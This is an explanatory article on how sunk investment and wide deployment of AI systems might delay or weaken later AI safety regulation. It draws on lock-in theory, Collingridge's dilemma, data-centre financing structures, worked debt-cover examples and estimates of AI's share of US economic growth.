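# Sunk capital and deployment scale as barriers to later AI safety rules

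## What are sunk capital and deployment scale, and why might they block later safety rules?

Sunk capital is money that investors have put into plants, machines or products and cannot get back by stopping or selling. Deployment scale is how widely people and organisations use a technology. Economists and technology policy scholars have long studied how the two affect regulation, mostly in older industries such as railways and electric power. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies have committed trillions of dollars to data centres and more than a billion people use the systems, while legislators are still arguing over which safety rules to adopt. The more that investment and use make rules harder to impose later, the more reason governments have to act before they fully understand the risks, instead of waiting to learn more.

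Several kinds of firm have money at stake. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models and sell access to them. Hyperscalers, the very large operators of cloud data centres such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, provide the computing power, and some also develop models. Chip makers such as Nvidia supply the specialised processors for the data centres. Lenders, including banks, bondholders and private credit funds, provide part of the money and expect to be repaid from future earnings. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, adds government agencies, including defence agencies, to the network that supports these companies, so the state that would write the rules also backs the industry.

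### Basic terms

A sunk cost is money that someone has spent and cannot recover by stopping or selling. Barham and Chavas (1997) measure it as the original investment, minus depreciation, minus what someone else would pay for the asset. A data centre that cost $10 billion and would sell for $3 billion on the day it opened has a sunk cost of $7 billion. The sunk part tends to be larger when an asset is more closely fitted to one site or industry. A building whose wiring and cooling suit only AI processors has few other buyers, but the processors can be moved and sold to another operator.

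The installed base is everything already in use when a government makes a rule, such as the cars on the road the day a legislature adopts an exhaust standard. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* how such a base can slow the move to a better technology. When people can only switch gradually, the first to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so each prefers to let others go first.

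A retroactive safety rule imposes new duties going forward on things that companies have already built or released. One example would be an order to test, by next year, an AI model that went on sale last year. Lawyers often mean something harsher by "retroactive". In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the health department had no authority to apply a cost limit it had reinstated in 1984 to payments from earlier years. A retroactive safety rule in the sense used here does not reclaim anything or punish past conduct.

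An owner may need to retrofit, which means changing something already built or released so that it meets the new rule, as when a power company adds a sulfur scrubber to a working coal plant. Or the legislature may grandfather what already exists, which means exempting it temporarily or permanently. The standard example is the New Source Review programme of the US Clean Air Act, which required costly sulfur dioxide controls on new boilers but not on existing ones, as Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues describe in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (2025).

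Such exemptions are common in American environmental law, according to Huber's *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2011), and the reasons for them are partly respectable. According to Hsu (2006), supporters argued in 1977 that a sudden change would upset owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that installing controls during construction is cheaper than adding them later. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) makes the same efficiency argument but warns that investors who count on protection from new rules may put too much money into harmful activities that governments have not yet regulated. Grist's column *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* says more bluntly that existing firms like rules that burden newcomers, and that legislators like to place the cost on factories not yet built.

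Lock-in occurs when changing course has become much harder than it was at the start. The usual example is the railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson used the same width for his railways out of habit. Most engineers later favoured a broader gauge, but by then a railway that switched would have been unable to run its trains on neighbouring lines.

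The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In one version, technique A has a payoff of 10 for its first user, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while technique B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. The first user picks A, which improves A slightly and leaves B at 4, so every later user picks A too. B is never adopted, even though its payoff would match A's after thirty adoptions of each and exceed it by 31 to 19 after ninety.

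Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the model's main critics, replied that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later, so a bad outcome that people can foresee and cheaply fix should not last. Puffert answers that people rarely have such foresight about new products. The critics' remedy also depends on buyers being willing to pay for the better technique. If the improvement is fewer accidents to third parties, no seller can count on recovering the discount.

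Sunk capital and deployment scale also differ in how long they last as barriers. Puffert considers persistence trivial when it rests only on durable equipment, since it ends when the equipment wears out. The Stephenson gauge outlived every original rail because wheels had to fit the track and each line had to fit the next. By the same reasoning, money spent on processors would stop being a barrier within years if companies stopped replacing them, while the working habits, contracts and software that customers have built around a model could persist through many generations of hardware.

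### Why money already spent still gives its owner something to defend

A sunk cost should not affect a rational decision about the future, because the money is gone whichever option the owner chooses. But the asset bought with that money continues to earn. Economists call its earnings above running costs quasi-rent, and a new rule can take them away.

Suppose the $10 billion data centre will run for six years and earn $2 billion a year above its running costs, or $12 billion in total (ignoring interest). Suppose also that a safety rule would cost the operator $1 billion a year. If the government adopts the rule before construction, the project would no longer recover its cost, so the company drops it and forgoes $2 billion of profit. If the government adopts the rule the day after opening, the company keeps the data centre running, because the remaining $6 billion of earnings is more than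 the $3 billion it would get from a sale. The rule then costs it $6 billion, three times as much. A permanent shutdown that day would cost it at least $9 billion. The company has more to lose from the same rule once it has built, so it would be rational to spend more on fighting it.

Sunk capital is different from the sunk-cost fallacy, which is the mistake of continuing with something because one has already paid for it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a radar-evading plane when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the remaining $1 million to finish. When students were asked about spending $1 million with no earlier investment, only 10 of 60 would go ahead. In a field experiment, they sold theatre season tickets at random prices. Buyers who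 had paid full price used more tickets in the first half of the season than buyers with a discount, but the difference had disappeared by the second half.

Politicians use the sunk cost fallacy as an argument. In 1981 two US senators defended the unfinished Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by arguing that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already invested. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, but note that the senators evidently thought this argument would persuade people. The paper also quotes a nuclear executive who wanted plants under construction before opponents could challenge the licences, by which time "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call that reasoning irrational, which seems too quick. If a plant is nine-tenths complete, spending the last tenth of the money yields a whole plant, which may be worthwhile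 even for someone who ignores past spending.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the owner had received the data centre as a gift. The fallacy would disappear because there would be no spending to justify, but the owner would still lose $6 billion to the rule. The hypothesis about AI rests mainly on this kind of loss, so it would still hold even if no executive or legislator committed the fallacy.

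### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But, as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

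In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) reconstructs Collingridge's argument from two conditions. To avoid a harm, people must know that a technology causes it and be able to alter that technology. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could have changed almost anything about its design, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling explain that he expected it to be worst for technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His case studies included nuclear power and the space shuttle. He also proposed remedies, chiefly to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. AI data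 centres have the high capital costs and specialised infrastructure he described, but a model's software is easier to alter, so AI only partly fits his list.

"Costly" in Collingridge's sentence covers both engineering and politics. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains the political part. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and diffuse. By the time regulators act, groups with an interest in the technology have formed around it. Yet the same article treats the strict form of the dilemma as refuted by experience. Industrial democracies put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Regulation lagged, sometimes badly, but mostly caught up. Regulating late succeeds only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, and many people who worry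 about advanced AI do not expect that condition to hold.

Croy objects to the dilemma's either-or framing, because knowledge grows gradually. Forecasts about the electric car in 1990 were far better than any about the car in 1908, so there may be a middle period in which people know enough to act and can still do so. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, think AI makes the dilemma worse, because companies keep deploying systems in high-stakes settings where the harm may surface only afterwards. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), agree that waiting is itself a decision but reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate, since legislators can amend a rule as they learn. They admit that in practice rules tend to stay unrevised,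 which is a reason to take care with early rules as well as late ones.

### What a safety rule could require of an existing system

How much an owner stands to lose depends heavily on the rule. A duty to report accidents takes some staff time. Compulsory testing of a model already on the market costs more, and the results may force the company to change or withdraw it. Security rules, such as those meant to stop thieves from copying a model, could require the company to refit data centres and restrict employees' access. Licensing puts all of an operator's earnings at risk, even if the licence is cheap, because the operator needs permission to continue. Limits on use prevent the company from serving particular customers or purposes. A halt to training stops work on the next model but lets the company keep earning from the current one. Halting service would end that revenue while the company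 still had loans to repay.

Existing law is towards the milder end of this range. Eguiluz and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as a risk-based scheme, with stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, healthcare and education. They also cite California's SB 53, which places duties on developers of the most advanced models. Biology has precedents for outright halts. Work on recombinant DNA stopped in the 1970s while experts assessed the danger, and the US government later suspended funding for experiments that made lethal influenza viruses more transmissible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that this control was strong because the danger lay in research, which public agencies fund and a small community of scientists carries out. The cases fit the hypothesis because there were no deployed systems to shut down, but public funding alone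 might account for them.

### The claim as a chain of four links

The hypothesis is easier to test in pieces:

1. Money and use accumulate around AI systems before governments adopt safety rules.
2. A rule adopted later would destroy part of the value of what companies have built and users rely on.
3. Those who would lose organise to stop the rule or soften it.
4. As a result the rule comes later, is weaker, or exempts what already exists.

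There is little doubt that capital and users are accumulating in AI, so evidence against the first step in the argument would have to concern how binding that accumulation is. If used processors sold for close to their purchase price, little of the money spent on them would be sunk. Similarly, a billion users would be a large market but not much of an obstacle to later rules if most customers could switch to another model in an afternoon.

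The claim about lost value fails if compliance takes only a small share of the quasi-rent, or if a rule makes the assets worth more. Eguiluz and colleagues give aviation as an example of the second. A person boarding a flight in the United States or Canada in 1959 had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash; in recent years, the chance in the United States or the EU has been about 1 in 29 million. They credit regulation with much of the improvement and with the public confidence that followed. Better engines and instruments also contributed, so the figures overstate the effect of regulation. Still, if AI companies asked for a rule that bound their existing systems, that would be evidence that they expected to gain from it.

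Jedlička imagines employees, suppliers and entrepreneurs who depend on AI forming a bloc to defend it, and displaced workers forming another to oppose it. This is conjecture, but it suggests that sunk capital might not block later rules if opponents organised as effectively as the industry, or if the industry split because chip makers, lenders and AI companies wanted different things. Heavy lobbying alone would not show that sunk capital drives resistance to rules, because rich companies lobby on many issues. A better test is to compare companies of similar wealth that have sunk different amounts into AI. If they fight a rule equally hard, sunk capital does not explain their opposition.

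The final step in the argument would be wrong if governments applied rules to existing systems as quickly and as strictly as to new ones. A late or weak rule is ambiguous evidence, because legislators may have delayed while they did not yet understand the risk, or exempted old systems because retrofits were too expensive for the safety they added. Bills that cover both existing and future systems provide the clearest evidence. If lobbying removes only the duties on existing systems, sunk investment is a likely cause. If both sets of duties are weakened together, the cause is probably something else, such as a general dislike of regulation or fear of falling behind a foreign rival.

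## How much money has been committed to AI, and who would lose it?

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (or Fed), took its first close look at how companies pay for AI data centres in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.)

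The Fed also added up what Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have promised to pay. Most of these promises are off-balance-sheet commitments, which bind a company to pay but do not count as debt in its accounts. The companies' actual debt is much smaller. Fed Governor Michael Barr expected it to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, although EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above that level by the middle of the year.

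Two weeks later, the Bank of England published its own estimate of slightly more than $4 trillion for the hyperscalers. That total combines debt already issued with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

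Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment (capital spending) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Some of this spending is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

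| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | Debt that companies issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing that borrowers still owed in October 2026 |
| About $800 billion | All debt on the balance sheets of the Fed's seven companies |
| Over $1 trillion | Leases that the seven have signed but that have not begun |
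| Over $2 trillion | The seven companies' guarantees and contract commitments |
| Close to $1 trillion | The largest US banks' exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose entities, private credit vehicles and utilities |
| Slightly over $4 trillion | Debt and commitments of the Bank of England's six hyperscalers |
| Up to $740 billion | Capital spending that four hyperscalers planned for 2026 |

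### Why the totals cannot be added together

Adding these figures would count the same money several times. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion from a bank to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease whose rent will repay the loan. The loan would count as the developer's debt and the bank's exposure, and the rent would count as the hyperscaler's commitment, so one building could add to three totals. Five companies are also on both central banks' lists, and the $1.1 trillion of outstanding debt includes much of what companies issued in 2026.

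The lease would also look bigger than the loan. At 7% interest, repaying $8 billion in equal instalments over 15 years costs about $0.88 billion a year, or $13.2 billion altogether. A lease with just enough rent to cover those payments would add $13.2 billion to the Fed's total, because the Fed did not discount the commitments, so a dollar due in 2041 counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. The Fed warns that the commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt.

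The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts that at around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Both this figure and the Fed's 31% can be right, because the Fed's covers more borrowers and leaves banks and other financial companies out of the comparison.

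Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's $3 trillion figure for commitments from the seven companies' filings. Most of it was the companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%, and the guarantor pays nothing unless something goes wrong. The $3 trillion is therefore an upper limit, and some of the richest companies in the world would bear most of the cost.

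None of these totals is an estimate of what a safety rule would cost, since that depends on the rule.

### How one off-balance-sheet deal works

A company that wants a data centre can pay for it, borrow for it, or get someone else to borrow for it. Hyperscalers have turned increasingly to the last of these. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual structure (the BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is an institution that central banks own). For a hypothetical $10 billion data centre, it could work like this:

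1. The hyperscaler and some investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that will own this one project and borrow against it. They put in $2 billion. The hyperscaler takes only a minority stake, which helps keep the vehicle's debt out of its own accounts.
2. The vehicle borrows the other $8 billion from private lenders. Many of them are private credit funds, which collect money from investors and lend it directly to companies. Banks may provide the vehicle with extra funding lines.
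3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease. Once the building opens, the vehicle will use the rent to pay the lenders. Until then the lease is one of the "not yet begun" leases in the Fed's figures.
4. The hyperscaler may also sign a take-or-pay contract, under which it pays for a minimum amount of electricity or computing capacity even if it uses less.
5. To reassure the lenders further, the hyperscaler may give a residual value guarantee, a promise that the asset will still be worth a stated sum on a later date. If it guarantees $4 billion and the building then sells for $3 billion, it pays the missing $1 billion.

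Chip makers give residual value guarantees too. When a smaller AI company borrows against the chips it is buying, the chip maker may promise the lender that the chips will keep a certain value. The chip maker sells more chips and takes on part of the risk that they become obsolete.

BIS calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing". The hyperscaler pays rent for years instead of a large sum upfront, but in economic terms it owes much the same as if it had taken out the loan.

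If a government banned the kind of training for which the hyperscaler wanted this data centre, the hyperscaler would still owe rent. It would take the loss and the lenders would be paid as before, unless the lease let the tenant leave when the law changed. A weaker tenant might not be able to pay, and the loss would then fall on others. Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio belonging to the developer SB Energy. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the guarantee pays out if particular tenants become insolvent or fail to pay, takes effect as the leases begin, and declines over 20 years. A safety rule that bankrupted an AI company renting space there could cost Nvidia a great deal, even if the rule placed no duties on chip makers.

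### Who would bear the losses

Shareholders would lose money before lenders, because a company must pay its debts before it pays its owners. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), AI companies accounted for about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, up from around a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares. Pension funds and ordinary savers with money in funds that track the index are therefore heavily invested in AI, even if they never chose to be.

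Shareholders have already taken losses larger than most safety rules could cause. In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq composite, a US index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, Morningstar reports. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank of England saw little effect on wider markets. A fall in share prices costs shareholders money but does not by itself cause defaults.

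New share listings will spread the ownership of AI companies more widely. SpaceX, which is partly an AI company, recently made the largest stock market debut in history, and in July the Bank of England expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public too. Private investors have carried most of the risk in those two companies, but pension funds could carry much more of it after a listing. A legislator who proposed a costly rule could then expect complaints about people's retirement savings. Control may not spread in the same way. According to the headline above The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*, Anthropic wanted special voting control for its seven co-founders before it listed. Founders with that control could accept an expensive safety rule that most shareholders opposed, or fight one that most would tolerate.

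The lenders are a more varied group. Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds are fairly safe, since most of these companies have little debt and high credit ratings. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to smaller firms) hold the riskier debt of developers and special-purpose vehicles. Private credit provided 34% of the financing for AI investment in 2025, up from 9% in 2024, according to an OECD estimate cited by the Bank of England.

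Life insurers matter because people depend on them for annuities and death benefits. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that private credit firms are among the main owners of AI assets, and that many of their parent companies also own life insurers and offload bad loans onto them. If such an insurer failed, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders, but only up to a cap for each one, so Dayen goes too far in suggesting that the funds cover everything. He does identify a real way for a loss on a data centre to reach people who have never heard of it. Pension funds that invest in private credit are exposed more directly.

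Banks are less exposed to AI losses than the Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion suggests. That figure includes loans to large technology firms and utilities, many of which would survive a fall in demand for AI, and the Fed considers the banking system sound. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank is more concerned about banks' links to other investors who would take heavy losses than about banks' direct losses. Bank of England staff modelled a 45% fall in US share prices over six quarters, along with a sharp rise in companies' borrowing costs, and concluded that British banks could withstand it.

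Central banks worry most that nobody can see clearly who would bear the losses. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". "Circular" refers to deals such as a chip maker investing in an AI company that then buys its chips. If a rule reduced that AI company's revenue, the chip maker could lose both a customer and part of its investment.

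Investors seem to worry more about weak demand than about regulation. The New York Fed asked 23 market contacts in September and October which shocks could threaten the financial system, and 87% named AI. The reasons EconoTimes lists are uncertain returns on AI spending and a possible fall in AI shares, not safety rules.

### How much of the money is really sunk

Most of the largest totals are for payments that companies have not yet made, so they are not strictly sunk costs. Some of the spending is only planned. The Bank of England notes that analysts' forecasts of what five hyperscalers would spend in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion in July 2026. Companies can drop their plans for 2028 at little cost if they have not signed contracts.

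A signed lease is harder to escape. The tenant has not yet paid rent, but will owe it even if a new rule prevents it from using the building as intended. It could look for a subtenant or, before construction gets far, pay the developer to cancel. The timing of a rule could therefore matter most for the $1 trillion of leases that have not begun. Some of the construction is still to be done, so a rule adopted now would waste less than the same rule adopted in three years. Take-or-pay contracts are slightly more flexible, because a buyer may be able to resell electricity or computing capacity that it does not need.

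An operator can sell its chips more easily than its building. After a ban on training very large models, it may not need to sell them, because it could use them to run existing models for customers. The Bank of England finds mixed evidence on how fast chips lose value. Shortages have kept up demand for older chips, but better designs could quickly make them obsolete.

Today's resale prices are a poor guide to what chips would sell for after a strict rule, though. When one operator goes bankrupt, its rivals can buy its chips. But if a rule reduced demand for computing at every operator in the country, many would want to sell at once, and export controls might keep foreign buyers away. A larger share of the purchase price would then be sunk than an ordinary sale would suggest.

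The data centre building has fewer possible buyers, although many businesses could use its land and grid connection. The Bank of England warns that an advanced AI data centre can quickly become outdated, even without any new rule, if it cannot support the latest chips.

The loans last much longer than the chips. Most of the debt for AI so far runs for more than ten years, and most of it has paid for buildings and facilities rather than the chips inside them. If a set of chips lasts five years, repaying a 15-year loan on the building depends on income from three successive sets, and the owner has bought only the first. Exempting existing chips from a new rule would therefore not fully protect the building's lenders, because the second and third sets must also earn enough to repay them.

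The money for the second and third sets is not sunk, and a company can consider the rules in force at the time of each purchase. JP Morgan estimates that companies may need over $2 trillion for AI chips in the next five years, according to the Bank of England. A legislature that acts during that time would do so before much of the money is spent.

### When a rule would cause a default

An illustrative example shows how debt changes the effect of a rule. A $10 billion data centre carries $8 billion of debt at 7% over 15 years, so it owes about $0.88 billion a year, as in the loan above. Its yearly revenue is $1.7 billion and its fixed running costs are $0.5 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion. That is about 1.37 times the yearly debt payment, a ratio called debt cover. When debt cover falls below 1, the data centre does not earn enough to pay its lenders.

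| Cut in revenue | Revenue | Left after running costs | Debt cover | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.70 billion | $1.20 billion | 1.37 | $0.32 billion |
| 15% | $1.45 billion | $0.95 billion | 1.08 | $0.07 billion |
| 20% | $1.36 billion | $0.86 billion | 0.98 | −$0.02 billion |

A safety rule that cuts revenue by 15% takes away almost four-fifths of the owners' yearly income from the project, but the lenders still get every payment. If the cut exceeds roughly 19%, the project can no longer cover its debt payments. At 20%, it defaults unless someone covers a gap of about $18 million a year. Trouble could start earlier, since lenders often require income to exceed debt payments by some margin.

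The data centre would keep running after a default, because it would still earn $0.86 billion a year above its running costs. The lenders could take it over or sell it. At 7% interest, fifteen years of that income is worth about $7.8 billion today, against the $8 billion they are owed. The owners would lose their $2 billion, and the lenders would lose about 2% of their money, before legal costs. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that revenue holds up for 15 years and that the running costs include new chips. If either assumption fails, the lenders would lose far more.

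Interest rates can matter as much as the safety rule. The Information reports that a recent Fed rate increase has drawn attention to the loans behind data centres and chips. If the owner in the example had borrowed at 9%, the yearly payment would be $0.99 billion, and the 15% cut that the owner could survive before would lower cover to about 0.95. The owner would probably blame the safety rule for the default, although the higher interest rate would be partly responsible.

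The example applies to a data centre that sells computing at market prices. If a hyperscaler has instead leased the whole building at a fixed rent, a rule that reduces the hyperscaler's revenue does not change the rent, so debt cover stays at 1.37 as long as the hyperscaler can pay.

Suppose a hyperscaler had paid for the same data centre from its profits. A 20% cut in revenue would still cost it $0.34 billion a year, but it would keep the remaining $0.86 billion and have no loan to default on. Hyperscalers paid for much of their earlier capacity in roughly this way and have only recently borrowed heavily, because their strong cash flows reduced their need for debt until 2026.

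So borrowing gives lenders a stake in a safety rule without making the rule more expensive. Lenders have little reason to oppose a mild rule and strong reason to oppose a severe one. Borrowing also lets the owner tell legislators that the rule will cause a default, a claim legislators can check if they can see the project's accounts. For the data centre in this example, at 7% interest, the claim would be false for any rule that cut revenue by less than about 19%.

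## Would strict AI safety rules bring down the economy?

A data-centre owner may warn that a safety rule would cause one project to default. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, has made a similar claim about the whole country. According to Asianet Newsable, he said in November 2025 that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". He cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment accounted for nearly half of the growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025.

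In May 2026 he went further and said that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He put AI's share of growth in the first quarter at 75%. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, gets a similar figure from official statistics, which show that investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that quarter's 2% growth.

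If Sacks is right, AI spending makes even legislators who owe the industry nothing reluctant to pass safety rules, because they don't want to cause a recession.

### How AI spending counts towards growth

Economists work out how much a type of spending contributes to growth by multiplying its share of GDP by its own growth rate. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, give the formula that they use at the Federal Reserve. Without a small correction for compounding, it is:

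contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × growth during the quarter × 4

Multiplying by 4 turns a quarterly rate into a yearly one. If investment in computers is 1.5% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter, it contributes 0.6 percentage points to annualized GDP growth.

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians estimate it largely from spending. Some of that spending goes on foreign goods, so they subtract imports. When a US company buys a $3 million server from Mexico, statisticians add $3 million to investment and subtract $3 million for the import, which leaves GDP unchanged.

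The correction for imports is large because American data centres run mostly on foreign hardware. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth before the correction and 0.14 after it, according to the Fed economists' figures in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). For the first quarter of 2026, the economists put the contribution at 0.73 points of 2.1% growth, or about 35%, which is less than half of Sacks' figure for that quarter.

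Economists disagree about how much AI contributes to US growth, partly because the national accounts have no entry for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) attributes about 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to technology investment. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, considers AI's contribution in 2025 "basically zero" (Gizmodo, *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*). *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) calculates the share in several ways for the same period and shows how much the result depends on the method.

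| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bove | First quarter of 2026 | No | 76% |
| Fed economists, in Axios | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |
| Knightley, broad definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, narrow definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 44% |
| Knightley, narrow definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |
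| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Yes | About 20% |

The correction may be slightly too large. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia, and Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the statistics may leave out some of the income American firms earn this way.

AI's share of growth can also be high simply because growth is low. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of only 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025. The Fed economists' 0.14 points would be 70% of that, which could be mistaken for dependence on AI even though 0.14 points is a tiny part of the economy's output.

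### What growth would have been without the spending

Even with a perfect figure for AI's contribution to GDP growth, legislators would not know what would happen if the spending stopped. In September 2026 a reader of the newsletter Slow Boring asked whether an AI slowdown would burst the bubble and sink the economy, so that politicians would feel forced to keep racing. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people who subtract data centres from GDP growth assume everything else stays fixed. Electricians who are not wiring data centres can wire blocks of flats, and lenders who are not financing chips can finance something else.

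AI appears to have taken resources from other industries. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) blames on competition from data centres. But some of the weakness in other industries has other causes. Knightley links a fall in other technology construction to the end of a federal programme that subsidised chip factories.

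In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) ran the Fed's model of the US economy with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports and that the Fed raised interest rates in response to the added demand, which held back industries such as housing. On those assumptions, the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose brought the total to 0.6%.

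If the boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", but warns that the result comes from a single model. That model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, only faster, whereas real busts can include forced sales and frightened lenders, which have no equivalent in a boom.

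That is also the main weakness in Yglesias's reply. Workers and money do move to other uses, but only if someone hires the workers and borrows the money. In autumn 2026, interest rates were high and the Fed was raising them, so homebuilders had little reason to take on idle electricians. How fast that would change depends partly on why rates are high. Baker describes a common view that AI borrowing caused most of the roughly one-percentage-point rise in the 10-year Treasury rate over the past year. If so, a halt to AI investment would make mortgages cheaper fairly quickly. He suspects that rates may instead have risen because investors expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher, in which case the Fed would have to cut that rate to make mortgages cheaper. It has plenty of room to cut, but it might hesitate with inflation at 3.8% in October.

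Lenders' losses could slow the adjustment further. If a rule caused defaults on data-centre loans, banks and private credit funds might lend less to everyone, including the businesses expected to hire the displaced workers. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) distinguishes between a bust that mostly hurts the technology industry, as in 2000, and a crash that spreads through lenders to the whole economy, as in 2008. Even in the milder bust, 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs, and a national recession began in March 2001.

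Ramzanali wants much stricter regulation of AI companies, yet he relies on the same kind of figure as Sacks. He says AI investment made up over 90% of growth in the first half of 2025, which is only possible if that investment includes spending on imports.

Most forecasters expect something closer to Furman's result. Capital Economics estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). It expects Taiwan and Korea, which supply the equipment, to suffer more. Builders would probably finish projects already under way, which would spread the fall over several years. In Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists most often expected the next recession in 2029 or later, but they named a collapse in AI spending as its likely cause. According to the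 Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), many people believe a large fall in AI investment could cripple growth even without a market crash.

### Testing costs little, but a halt could cost a lot

All these forecasts concern a collapse in investment, and most safety rules would not cause one. If testing, incident reporting and security checks cost the industry $5 billion a year, that would equal about 0.6% of the roughly $840 billion a year that Furman estimates is spent on data centres and their equipment. Much of the money would pay testers and engineers in the United States, whose work counts towards GDP. A company that had to wait three months for test results before releasing a model would lose some revenue, but it could use its data centres to run older models in the meantime.

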